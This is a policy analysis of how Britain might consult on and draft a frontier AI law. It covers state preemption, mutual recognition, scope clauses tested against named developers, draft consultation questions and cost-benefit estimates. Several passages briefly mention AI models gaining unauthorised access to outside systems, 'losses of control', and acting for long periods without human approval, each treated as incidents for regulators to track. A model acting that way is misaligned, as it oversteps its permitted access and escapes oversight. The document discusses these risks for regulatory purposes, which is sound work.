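| **Nothing** | Probably continue, because a developer can obey both laws | Probably continues, for the same reason | Probably continues |
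| **No state rules on frameworks or incident reports** | Disputed, because the audits check compliance with frameworks | Ends | Probably continues |
| **No state regulation of frontier development** | End | Ends | Disputed, unless the federal law protects general consumer and nuisance laws |

One argument for a single federal rule is that separate state rules multiply compliance costs. If fifty states followed New York, a developer might have to register fifty times, pay fifty levies and report one incident to fifty offices. The democratic objection to state rules is that a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so it will tend to follow the strictest state everywhere, and Texans will live with a rule they had no vote on. The federal government also has classified information and nuclear and biological specialists that no state can match.

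Compliance costs are a weak argument for preempting the existing frontier laws. Their definitions are nearly identical, and a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Conflicting laws are a bigger problem in areas such as hiring, where states may define unfair treatment differently and require different paperwork from thousands of employers. A preemption clause that covers both subjects would abolish the frontier laws because of conflicts that arise mainly in other areas.

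States also try policies that Congress won't. Within about ten months, California passed a disclosure law, New York added a register and Illinois added audits, while Congress passed nothing. If a single national rule got any of these choices wrong, the mistake would stand until Congress corrected it.

American banking shows why displacing state law can be risky. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state lending laws, including some written to stop abusive mortgages, without putting equally strict federal rules in their place. Economists still argue about how much this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010.

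A sensible compromise would make the definitions, the reporting form and the deadline uniform, since differences between states add cost but little safety. States could keep duties that have no federal counterpart, such as Illinois's audits. A state duty would lapse only when its federal replacement was in force and an agency had the staff to run it. California can hardly object to preemption on principle, because SB 53 itself overrides city and county rules adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

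### Accepting another government's work

A legislature cannot preempt another country's laws, but it can reduce duplication through mutual recognition, in which each government accepts work a company has done for the other. Governments can recognize a whole set of rules, so that a company that obeys one law counts as obeying the other, or they can accept only the evidence, such as a test result or an inspection.

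Medicines regulators use both mutual and one-way recognition. The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Since 2024, Britain has had a faster procedure for medicines already approved by regulators in places such as the United States, the EU and Japan, although British officials still make the final decision. This recognition is one-way because Britain doesn't demand the same in return. SB 53 also allows one-way recognition, since California can accept federal incident reports in place of its own.

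A British frontier law could let regulators accept the risk report a developer had sent to the European Commission and request only what was missing. This would weaken the cost argument for staying out of Britain. Accepting a report written for California would work less well for the EU, because the EU's code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation of people, which isn't among the catastrophic risks California defines.

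Governments should find it easier to rely on each other's test results than on each other's judgements about acceptable risk. If AISI found that a model could break into a defended network in five hours, American officials would learn as much from the result as British ones, provided they knew the exact version tested, whether its safeguards were on, and which tools it had. The two governments could still disagree about whether to allow the model's release.

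Recognition can also encourage companies to seek out the most lenient regulator. If Britain accepted safety assessments from ten countries, developers would get theirs from the least strict. Britain would therefore need to recognise particular tests instead of entire countries, repeat a sample of those tests, and be able to withdraw recognition quickly.

It would also need permission to share what it learned. According to Telecompaper, the government has said it will restrict international information sharing under the cyber bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. That includes the United States and the EU, where most of the relevant law is, but not South Korea. If a future frontier law copied the restriction, Britain couldn't share confidential test results with South Korea, one of the few governments that already regulate these models.

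## What must a consultation settle before a bill is drafted?

Before anyone can draft a British frontier AI bill, ministers have to decide which harms it addresses, whom it regulates and what triggers its duties. They also have to decide when the duties begin, what they are, who enforces them, what the penalties are, and who may change any of this later. The order matters because each decision narrows the later ones. If ministers consult on fines before deciding which harms the bill addresses, respondents will have different laws in mind when they answer.

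Some of these decisions are political, and ministers have to make and defend them. Others depend on facts that developers, researchers or hospitals know and the government doesn't. A consultation should state the government's political preferences so that people can object to them, but most of its questions should be about the facts.

### Eight decisions in order

Choosing which harms a bill should address is a political decision, because respondents to a consultation can say how likely each harm is but have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. The British government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough (2026) adds in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. The government's definition covers both a biased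 hiring tool and an engineered pandemic. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, or profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. A bill about those harms would have to regulate employers and prisons, and a compute threshold would be almost useless because a very small program can do both things.

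Whom to regulate depends partly on a factual question, namely who can prevent the harm the bill is meant to address. The Joint Committee says developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. Respondents could help test that claim by submitting their contracts.

The consultation must next settle the trigger. Officials can count the companies a threshold would cover, but how many the state should supervise is a political choice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) made a case for binding requirements on a small number of developers without settling how many. Its glossary describes them as organisations that invest "large amounts of resource" in the most capable foundation models, but without a figure for "large", a company can't tell whether it is included.

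Developers know when their staff first use a new model and when its weights become worth stealing, so they can help decide when duties should begin. They also know what each duty would cost. Ministers still have to decide how much delay and expense is acceptable.

A consultation has to settle what duties the law will impose before it settles who will enforce them. A law that only requires companies to publish documents needs a few lawyers to enforce it, but one that requires tests needs scarce specialists. According to Narayan, AISI has more than 100 of them. AISI can say how many more a testing regime would need, but whether the regulator should report to a minister is a political question.

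Sanctions depend on who is in scope and what the regulator can prove. Respondents can say what size of fine would change a company's behaviour, but Parliament has to decide whether an executive should ever go to prison. The rule for updating comes last because it determines who may reopen the earlier decisions. It mostly concerns how power is divided between ministers and Parliament, though evidence on how quickly past thresholds went out of date would help.

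Ministers may have to revise earlier decisions as they settle later ones. For example, if respondents show that no available test can detect a dangerous ability, ministers will have to choose a different trigger for it.

### The Commons committee's agenda

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, which are the closest thing Britain has to an official agenda. Most of them presuppose a decision about whom the law covers.

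| Gap | Decision it belongs to | Scope or trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| **I. Acceptable harms and risk thresholds** | Harms; trigger | Concerns both, since a risk threshold could become a capability trigger |
| **II. Powers of access to models** | Regulator's powers | Assumes they are settled |
| **III. Independent verification** | Duties | Assumes they are settled |
| **IV. Internal deployment, training and containment** | Stage | Concerns the trigger, because duties would start before release |
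| **V. Safety evidence before release** | Duties | Assumes scope, and takes release as the trigger |
| **VI. Incident reporting** | Trigger; duties | Concerns the trigger, because someone must define an incident |
| **VII. Power to restrict or halt deployment** | Regulator's powers | Assumes scope, but needs a standard of evidence |
| **VIII. Irreversible release** | Stage; duties | Concerns the trigger, which would be publishing the weights |
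| **IX. Liability and redress** | Sanctions | Assumes they are settled |
| **X. Whistleblowers** | Duties | Assumes that the law says which employers it covers |

None of the ten gaps is about which developers a law should cover, so a government could promise to close all of them and still be unable to tell the French developer Mistral whether it had to comply.

The committee also describes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. These apply to different parties. A criminal offence of using a model to attack a hospital needs no compute threshold, because it can apply to anyone. Digital rights would give remedies to people harmed by AI, often against the organisation that used it. A convention would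 bind governments, and the committee has called for evidence on one for 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

Only the duty to prevent harm, and perhaps some of the targeted legislation, needs a definition of a frontier developer. The committee wants ministers to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. It should appear before or alongside the consultation. Otherwise people with legitimate complaints about facial recognition will reasonably raise them in a frontier consultation, and officials will learn little about frontier models from their answers.

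### What belongs in the statute?

The Tony Blair Institute paper would leave thresholds, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats largely to secondary legislation. This is sensible for metrics and formats, which engineers will want to revise every few months, but less convincing for model access. Whether the state can demand a company's unreleased model is a question of principle that Parliament should decide, even if regulations later set how many queries officials may run.

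The statute should therefore name the harms, the kind of company covered, the kind of trigger, each duty and each power, and fix the maximum penalties and the right of appeal. Regulations can set the values of thresholds, the rules for counting compute, the tests and their passing levels, and the contents of forms. The statute should also establish the regulator's independence. According to the institute's paper, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, was supposed to become independent but never did, which reduced its effectiveness.

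The first thresholds should go in a schedule to the Act, which ministers could then amend by regulation. If the Act contained no numbers, it would cover nobody until ministers made regulations, and MPs would have to vote on it without knowing whom it would affect.

The main argument for giving ministers wide powers is speed, since a new Act may take a year or more and has to compete with every other department's bills. Wide powers also let the government begin before it knows everything, as ministers are doing with October's AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

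The case against them is that consultation comes after Parliament has granted the power, perhaps with as little debate as Smith expected for the October amendment. A later vote on the regulations is a weak safeguard against misuse, since the House of Commons has not rejected a statutory instrument (the usual form of secondary legislation) since 1979.

Ministers can still act almost as quickly under tighter limits. The Act could let them move the compute threshold by up to a factor of ten in either direction, but not add a new kind of harm or duty. For emergencies, British law already allows regulations to take effect at once and lapse after a fixed period, often 28 days, unless both Houses approve them. The Tony Blair Institute paper also mentions giving ministers interim powers until a regulator exists. Those powers should have an expiry date, because departments tend to keep temporary arrangements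 that suit them.

### Three scope clauses and eleven developers

Officials can find out a good deal about a scope clause by applying it to real companies before they consult. Here are three possible definitions of a frontier developer:

- **Clause A (compute only):** a person who has trained a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^25 operations, or has begun a training run intended to exceed that amount.
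- **Clause B (compute and revenue):** a person who meets clause A and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- **Clause C (research spending or designation):** a person whose group spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or whom the regulator has designated because one of its models reached a level set by regulations in a dangerous ability.

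A real clause would also require a link to Britain, such as offering a model there. The table does not apply that condition. "Est." marks an estimate by Epoch AI or the press or, for research spending, an inference from the company's size and funding. "Calc." marks a total calculated by applying the 6ND formula to the developer's published figures, counting only active parameters where the model has inactive ones.

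| Developer | Largest compute figure available | Group revenue, 2025 unless stated | Frontier research spending per year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | 5 × 10^25, Gemini Ultra (est.) | $403bn | Over $1bn (est.) | In | In | In |
| **OpenAI** | 2.1 × 10^25, GPT-4 (est.) | $13bn (est.) | Over $1bn (est.) | In | In | In |
| **Anthropic** | 1.5 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4 (est.) | Over $4bn (est.) | Over $1bn (est.) | In | In | In |
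| **Meta** | 3.8 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B (calc.) | $201bn | Over $1bn (est.) | In | In | In |
| **xAI** | 4.6 × 10^26, Grok-3 (est.) | Over $2bn, including the social network X (est.) | Over $1bn (est.) | In | In | In |
| **Aramco** | 1.05 × 10^25, Metabrain (calc.) | Over $400bn (2024) | Unpublished, probably under $1bn (est.) | In | In | Probably out |
| **Mistral** | 2.1 × 10^25, Mistral Large 2 (est.) | Under $500m (est.) | Under $1bn (est.) | In | Out | Only if designated |
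| **Alibaba** | 4.8 × 10^24, Qwen3-235B (calc.) | About $140bn (year to March 2025) | Probably over $1bn (est.) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably in |
| **DeepSeek** | 3.3 × 10^24, V3 (calc.) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Out on this figure | Out on this figure | Probably only if designated |
| **Z.ai** | 6.8 × 10^24, GLM-5 (calc.) | About $45m (2024) | About $300m in all research (2024) | Out on this figure | Out | Only if designated |
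| **Safe Superintelligence** | Unpublished | None, as it has no product (est.) | Unpublished | Unknown | Out | Unknown |

Several of the compute figures are old, so DeepSeek or Z.ai may since have trained a model above the 10^25 threshold. The age of the figures doesn't matter for companies already above it, because clause A covers anyone who has ever trained such a model.

All three clauses cover the five best-known American developers, so the choice between them determines which other developers are covered. Adding the revenue test removes Mistral, one of Europe's leading developers, but keeps Aramco, an oil company whose one known large model barely passes the threshold. If Mistral's sales grew past $500 million, clause B would cover it even if its models had not changed. Clause C probably covers neither company, unless a test gave the regulator reason to designate one of them.

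Z.ai is the most important case. It made the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, yet its published figures put it below every numerical threshold in the three clauses, so only designation would cover it. Enforcement might then be as difficult as it was for Italy with DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, but British hospitals and banks would at least have an official warning about the model.

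Alibaba's position depends on how many of Qwen3-Max's parameters are active for each token, which it hasn't published. It has said that the model has more than a trillion parameters in total and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If more than about 46 billion parameters are active, training passed 10^25 operations. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, is even harder to classify. It had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Clause B excludes it whatever it builds, and the regulator couldn't designate it based on test results without access to a model.

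Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would remove Mistral and Aramco. On the figures in the table, it would also remove Google, OpenAI and Meta, but these public figures are poor. Google and OpenAI have almost certainly trained much larger models since.

Combining clauses A and C looks best. Clause A would trigger light duties, such as notifying the regulator and securing the weights, which Mistral and Aramco could easily afford, and clause C would trigger the heavier ones. But for five of the eleven developers, at least one result depends on a figure that isn't public. Officials should ask for those figures in confidence before they settle on a number.

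### A model set of questions

These questions are in the same order as the decisions. Each gives options, including at least one that a sceptic of regulation could choose, and asks for evidence the respondent is likely to have.

| | Question | Options | Evidence requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Which harms should a frontier law address? | Mass casualties and very large damage; also attacks on essential services; also large-scale harm to rights; none that existing law doesn't cover | Incidents and near misses, and the existing law that applied to each |
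| **2** | Who is best placed to prevent each harm? | Developer; company that modifies the model; organisation that uses it; host | Contracts and technical records showing who can change safeguards, see logs or cut off a user |
| **3** | Which definition of a frontier developer should the law use? | Clause A; clause B; clause C; A for light duties and C for heavy ones; none | How each clause would classify your company, with workings |
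| **4** | Where should any compute threshold be? | 10^25; 10^26; a tenth of the largest model to date; no threshold | Compute for your three largest models, what you counted, and the margin of error |
| **5** | How should a financial test treat company groups? | Count all revenue; count AI revenue only; count AI research spending only; no financial test | Ownership chart, and AI spending by each affiliate |
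| **6** | What should allow the regulator to designate a developer? | Test results; number of users; either; no power to designate | Tests that distinguish dangerous models, with their error rates and cost |
| **7** | When should security duties begin? | Before training; once training passes a set amount of compute; at first internal use; at release | Dates of each stage for your last two models, and the cost of securing the weights |
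| **8** | Which internal uses should require notice to the regulator? | Any staff use; access to training code or security systems; long periods without human approval; none | Number of models in each group over the past year |
| **9** | Which incidents should developers report? | Those that cause serious harm; also any unauthorised access to outside systems; also failed attempts; none | Number of each in the past year, and days taken to detect them |
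| **10** | What should a developer do before publishing the weights of a highly capable model? | Nothing extra; test a version without refusals; offer the model through its own servers first | Misuse found after earlier releases, and research that a delay would have prevented |
| **11** | How long should officials have to test a model before release? | No right to test; 21 days; 45 days; 45 days with one extension | Timetable of a recent launch, showing which tests could run in parallel |
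| **12** | What is the right maximum penalty? | Fixed sum; percentage of turnover; court orders without fines | What a company could save by not complying, and the effect of penalties in similar industries |
| **13** | Who should be able to change the thresholds? | Parliament only; ministers within limits; the regulator | How often a threshold set in 2023 would have needed changing, and why |
| **14** | What would these duties add to the ones you already have? | Nothing; small changes to existing documents; substantial new work | Staff time and cost for each duty, excluding work you do under EU or American law |

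Respondents who run hospitals or charities won't have most of this evidence, so the consultation should specify who each question is for. It should also let developers answer questions 4, 8 and 9 confidentially, since these cover information they don't want competitors to see.

A bad version of question 9 might read: "Do you agree that developers should take proportionate steps to report serious AI incidents?" Almost everyone would agree, including people who want no new law and people who want to ban frontier training, because each can decide what "proportionate" and "serious" mean. The phrase "do you agree" also nudges people towards yes. If 94 percent of respondents agreed, ministers could cite the figure in a press release, but they still wouldn't know what to write in the bill.

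A usable consultation would ask whether a developer should have to report that its model gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, even if nobody was hurt. It would also ask developers how many times this had happened in the past year and how long each case took to detect. Drafters could turn the answer to the first question into a clause, and use the incident data to estimate how many reports the regulator would receive and whether a 72-hour reporting deadline would be useful if companies typically take two months to notice.

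The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. That is a fair question for a minister, who has to defend a policy as a whole. The same question in a public consultation would mostly draw opinions, so officials would do better to name one commitment and ask for evidence of whether companies have kept it.

### Estimating costs and benefits when the harms are rare

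A British government bill that regulates business normally comes with an impact assessment, which compares its costs and benefits with those of doing nothing. This works well for seatbelt laws because crashes are common and officials can count them. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way, and an assessment that recorded the benefits as zero for lack of data would be misleading.

A better approach is to estimate the costs first and then ask how much the law would have to reduce the risk to justify them. If ten developers each spent an extra £2 million a year on compliance and the regulator cost £30 million, the total would be £50 million.

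Delay may cost more than compliance. The business committee cites OECD-based estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, so losing a month of that benefit would cost about £3.2 billion. Suppose a British law made four more releases in every hundred a month late, matching the gap between the EU and Britain in the study Smith cites. If every release mattered equally, the delays would cost about £127 million, bringing the total to £177 million a year.

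British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million when they assess road schemes, so a catastrophe that killed 50,000 people would count as a loss of about £100 billion. To justify a cost of £177 million a year, the law would have to reduce the annual chance of such a catastrophe by about 0.18 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.82 percent. If the chance was only 0.1 percent, even a law that eliminated the risk wouldn't be worth its cost on these figures. Respondents can debate these figures far more productively than whether AI is dangerous.

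The result depends heavily on the worst case. Suppose one catastrophe in a hundred would cost £10 trillion and the rest £100 billion each. The average loss would then be £199 billion, and the law would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.09 percentage points. The assessment should therefore show results for several sizes of disaster, not just the average.

Data on near misses can narrow the range for the probability of a catastrophe. If developers had 100 losses of control a year and one in 20,000 led to a catastrophe, the annual chance would be about 0.5 percent. The one-in-20,000 figure would still be a guess, but reports describing how each incident stopped would improve it. An ordinary assessment would miss this benefit of incident reporting. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that legislating before the government understood the risks could leave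 Britain unable to adapt quickly. That is a good reason to postpone expensive duties, but it supports cheap ones that help the government understand the risks.

Some effects count as both costs and benefits. Defenders would also get models late, and Narayan reported that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. But the business committee thinks people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so a law that increased trust might speed up the economic benefits. Nobody has measured that effect reliably, so it should appear as a separate scenario and not be added to the total.

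Officials should also assess each duty separately. In this example, testing before release probably causes nearly all of the delay. Without it, the other duties would cost about £50 million and would break even if they reduced the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points. Testing would add £127 million and would have to reduce the risk by a further 0.13 percentage points to break even. Ministers might reasonably conclude that the other duties were worth passing immediately and that the testing duty needed better evidence.

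## How should the consultation be run, and what do past ones show?

English law doesn't generally oblige ministers to consult the public before they introduce a bill. If they choose to consult, though, they must do it properly, and a court can rule that they didn't. The standard comes from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Stephen Sedley, then a barrister, proposed four requirements, which the higher courts later adopted, as Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) explains. A public body must:

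- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
- give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently;
- allow adequate time;
- conscientiously take the answers into account when it decides.

In the Haringey case, the UK Supreme Court held that the same standards apply whether the duty to consult comes from a statute or from judge-made law. The council had asked residents about cutting council tax relief by 18 to 22 percent and hadn't mentioned any other way to save the money. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful but refused to order a new one, because that would have been disproportionate. Mathew Purchase, commenting on the case, says a public body may still consult on a preferred option but will often have to say much more about the alternatives it rejected.

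A consultation on frontier AI could easily fail these tests. In December 2026 the business secretary rejected a legal duty to test models before release. If the government consulted on that duty a few months later, it would have to show that it was willing to change its mind. If it preferred a compute threshold, it should explain why it had rejected a spending test and the option of no law. Government guidance sets no minimum consultation period, but 12 weeks was the norm until 2012 and still seems right when the respondents include hospitals and charities.

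A court won't strike down an Act because the consultation before it was unfair, so challengers have to sue early. In 2007 the High Court ruled against a consultation on new nuclear power stations, partly because the government had told people too little about costs and waste. It consulted again and announced its decision 11 months after the judgment.

Before a US agency makes a regulation, it must normally publish a proposal, take written comments and explain the final version. A court can cancel the regulation if the agency ignored a significant objection. This "notice and comment" procedure doesn't bind Congress, so the sponsors of a federal frontier AI bill can consult as much or as little as they like. The European Commission normally allows 12 weeks for comments on major legislation and four weeks for comments on a draft delegated act, such as one changing the AI Act's compute threshold.

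### The bill Britain keeps promising

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, and drew 409 written responses in 12 weeks. In one question, the government asked whether people agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool for governing foundation models. Supporters and opponents of compute thresholds could both answer yes. The government replied in February 2024, 33 weeks after the consultation closed. It kept the same approach but accepted that a few developers might need binding rules later.

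Labour's manifesto in June 2024 promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech in July, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament, repeated the aim but named no bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come the following year. By February 2025 the press was reporting that ministers had delayed it to stay in step with the Trump administration, and by June that they had delayed it again to prepare a larger bill that also dealt with copyright. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill. Ministers had said several times that they would consult on rules for frontier developers, but never opened the consultation.

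Under Andy Burnham the government has sounded more worried but no more definite. In September a spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). At the Labour Party conference that month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasons, which were that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

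John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence, and a developer that infringes copyright usually risks a lawsuit, not a prosecution. A bigger problem with Narayan's argument is that copyright law does little about a model trained in California and sold to a British hospital, which is the main case a frontier law would cover. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

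Burnham gave a different reason on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before a national bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants G20 governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027. He acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then, and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill doesn't fully deal with AI. He has set no timetable for a separate bill, though the Prime Minister's Office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

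An agreed set of principles would give a British bill a template and spare developers some duplication. But the compact would not bind companies in Britain until Parliament legislated, and waiting for it would use up most of the time left to legislate before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. If ministers opened a 12-week consultation after the summit, took 12 weeks to respond and four months to draft the bill, and Parliament then took a year to pass it, the Act would pass in about September 2029. A consultation that opened in January 2027 could finish before the summit and give British negotiators evidence to use there.

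Events may also overtake the consultation. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham says that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

### Four other attempts

The European Union, California, the British government and three members of Congress have each consulted on AI rules differently. The EU ran two exercises at the same time, one to draft its code of practice and the other to write guidelines on which models the AI Act covers.

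| Process | Who took part | Length | What changed | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | Nearly 1,000 participants, led by independent chairs | Nine months, with three public drafts | Compulsory risks fell from six to four | Developers had extra access to the chairs |
| **EU guidelines** | Anyone who answered a public survey | 30 days for comments | Guide figure for a general-purpose model rose from 10^22 to 10^23 operations | Final text came two weeks before the duties began |
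| **California working group** | Academics, outside reviewers and more than 60 respondents | Nine months, including three weeks for comments | Stronger criticism of thresholds based only on compute | No draft clauses to comment on |
| **UK copyright and AI** | About 11,500 respondents | Ten weeks | Government dropped its preferred option | It seemed to have decided already |
| **SAFE AI Act outline** | Experts and others who choose to reply | Open since 19 November 2026, with no stated deadline | Too early to know | No legal text |

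#### Europe

The first draft of the code listed six risks for developers to assess, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final version doesn't list either as a separate compulsory risk. A shorter list is clearer for developers, but automated AI research is what alarmed Burnham in November 2026. Groups that campaign against corporate lobbying complained that developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most participants only had large online meetings. Developers know the most about which tests are practical, so the chairs could have kept the workshops and published a record of what each company asked for.

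The consultation on the guidelines produced a more useful result in a month. The Commission proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, so developers and researchers could check which of their own models it covered. The threshold would have included many modest models, and the Commission raised it tenfold, to 10^23.

#### California

Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Governor of California (2025) published the group's draft the following March and invited comments. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Respondents disagreed about whether compute thresholds were useful, but all accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws. Others complained that the draft didn't define an "adverse event" precisely.

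The final report did not argue for any particular bill, so legislators could choose what to take from it. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the recommendations, and the bill's sponsor thanked Newsom for convening the group in a statement published by the Governor of California (2025). But the group had warned against ordinary company measures that don't separate a firm's AI work from the rest of its business, and SB 53 uses a corporate group's total revenue. After the comments, the group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, and suggested that agencies might have the power to widen it. California adopted a narrow definition but gave no agency the power to widen it, and a year later the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the definition.

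California's second round was much faster, with Newsom's order in September 2026 and the new report in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names four expert advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who had reviewed the first report. The recommendations go much further than SB 53 and include mandatory state standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The speed is impressive, but four advisers can't replace the range of people who commented on the first report, especially for powers this strong.

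#### Copyright in Britain

The British government's copyright consultation opened in December 2024 with four options. Ministers preferred to let developers train on protected work unless the owner opted out. Of those who used the online form, 3 percent supported this, while 88 percent wanted licences to be required in every case. By March 2026 ministers had abandoned their preference.

This consultation described its alternatives, so it did better than Haringey's on the point that lost the council its case. It failed politically because many artists thought the decision had already been made. The percentages don't measure public opinion, since people whose income was at stake had the most reason to reply, but ministers did learn from them how hard the option would be to pass. Ministers consulting on frontier AI can still state a preference if they also say what would change it. For example,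 they could propose a threshold of 10^25 operations and promise to raise it if respondents show that it would cover more than thirty companies.

#### An outline in Congress

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline before the full text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Don Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking input from experts and safety leaders and want to encourage wider discussion. This is a good time to ask, because an outline is easy to change. But a developer can't tell from an outline whether a definition covers it, and without a closing date, commenters will find it hard to know when they are too late.

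The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, shows how publishing the actual wording lets critics point to specific clauses. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the sponsors sought feedback before introducing it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it displaced state laws so broadly. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the sponsors introduced one part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new bill no longer exempted developers without revenue from every frontier duty, though the timing doesn't prove that the comments caused the change.

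### Evidence that is missing, secret or out of date

Developers hold most of the evidence a British consultation would need, but the government has no general power to make them provide it. Officials could publish an estimate for every missing figure and say that they will use it unless somebody supplies a better one. For example, if Alibaba didn't disclose how many parameters its largest model uses for each token, officials would assume that the model's training compute exceeded 10^25 operations. Some estimates will be wrong, and companies won't correct errors that help them, so the estimates should be slightly unfavourable to whoever holds the data.

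Hospitals, charities and small laboratories may want to answer the consultation but have no staff to do it. Paying forty of them £10,000 each would cost £400,000. The government would have to choose the recipients openly, or critics would accuse it of paying for support.

#### Mass-produced answers

In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on an American health policy proposal. They made up more than half of the comments the government received on it, and people he tested couldn't reliably tell them from human ones. Current models would write such comments far better.

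Banning AI-written answers would be impossible to enforce and would exclude some good ones. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a reader who worked through all 269 pages of the Great American AI Act in about a week with the help of Anthropic's Fable model, which few volunteers would have managed alone. Officials should group identical arguments, count each one once, and give weight to the evidence behind it. They should also verify which organisation an answer comes from. Identity checks may frighten off employees who want to criticise their employer, so those employees would need a confidential channel.

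Officials will probably use AI to sort the answers as well. They shouldn't use a model made by a company that has responded, and someone should read a random sample in full to check the sorting. This takes longer, but it would help the government show that it had considered the answers conscientiously.

A randomly chosen panel can help establish how much risk the public will accept, which counting arguments doesn't settle. Climate Assembly UK brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020 and cost about £520,000. A panel on AI would cost a similar amount and take several months, but it could run alongside the written consultation.

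#### Trade secrets

A developer could submit a full answer for officials and a redacted one for publication, and the government could publish totals, such as the number of unauthorised intrusions across all developers. But other respondents can't challenge evidence they haven't seen. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service, had acted unfairly when it refused to give a drug company a working copy of the economic model behind its decision. NICE had argued that the model was confidential. A government that based a threshold on secret figures could face a similar challenge. It should publish its method and let outsiders run it with invented data, and accept that some companies will disclose less as a result.

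#### New models

A 12-week consultation and a 12-week response together take almost half a year. If Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2027 is right, developers will train about eleven new models above 10^26 operations in that time. The government could set a closing date for evidence but reopen the consultation once, for two weeks, if something important happened. Large companies could reply at short notice more easily than charities, so officials should limit the extra round to the new event. English courts normally require a fresh consultation only if the proposal has changed fundamentally, so a new test result or a revised threshold wouldn't usually mean starting again.

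The California group made a smaller update of this kind between March and June 2025, adding material on distillation, better algorithms and models that companies use only internally.

### Faster routes

In a call for evidence, officials ask for facts without proposing a policy. They can launch one within weeks and keep it open for six or eight weeks, but respondents can't object to specific clauses because none have been drafted yet. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has already issued one on a global AI convention. The government could use the same method to collect incident numbers and compliance costs, where it needs data more than opinions.

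Publishing a draft bill lets respondents test the wording, and a committee of MPs and peers can question ministers about it. The process can also be slow. The government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and the Act didn't pass until October 2023. Political arguments about free speech took up much of that time, and a short bill about a dozen companies might avoid them.

Parliament could also legislate first and leave the consultation until the regulations stage, as it is doing with the AI clause in the cyber bill. This is the quickest way to create a power, but respondents can then influence only how ministers use it. Ministers would also have to take the later consultation seriously. In 2023 the High Court cancelled regulations that let agencies supply workers to cover for strikers, because the minister had relied on answers to a consultation held seven years earlier. Answers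 about frontier AI could be out of date after one year.

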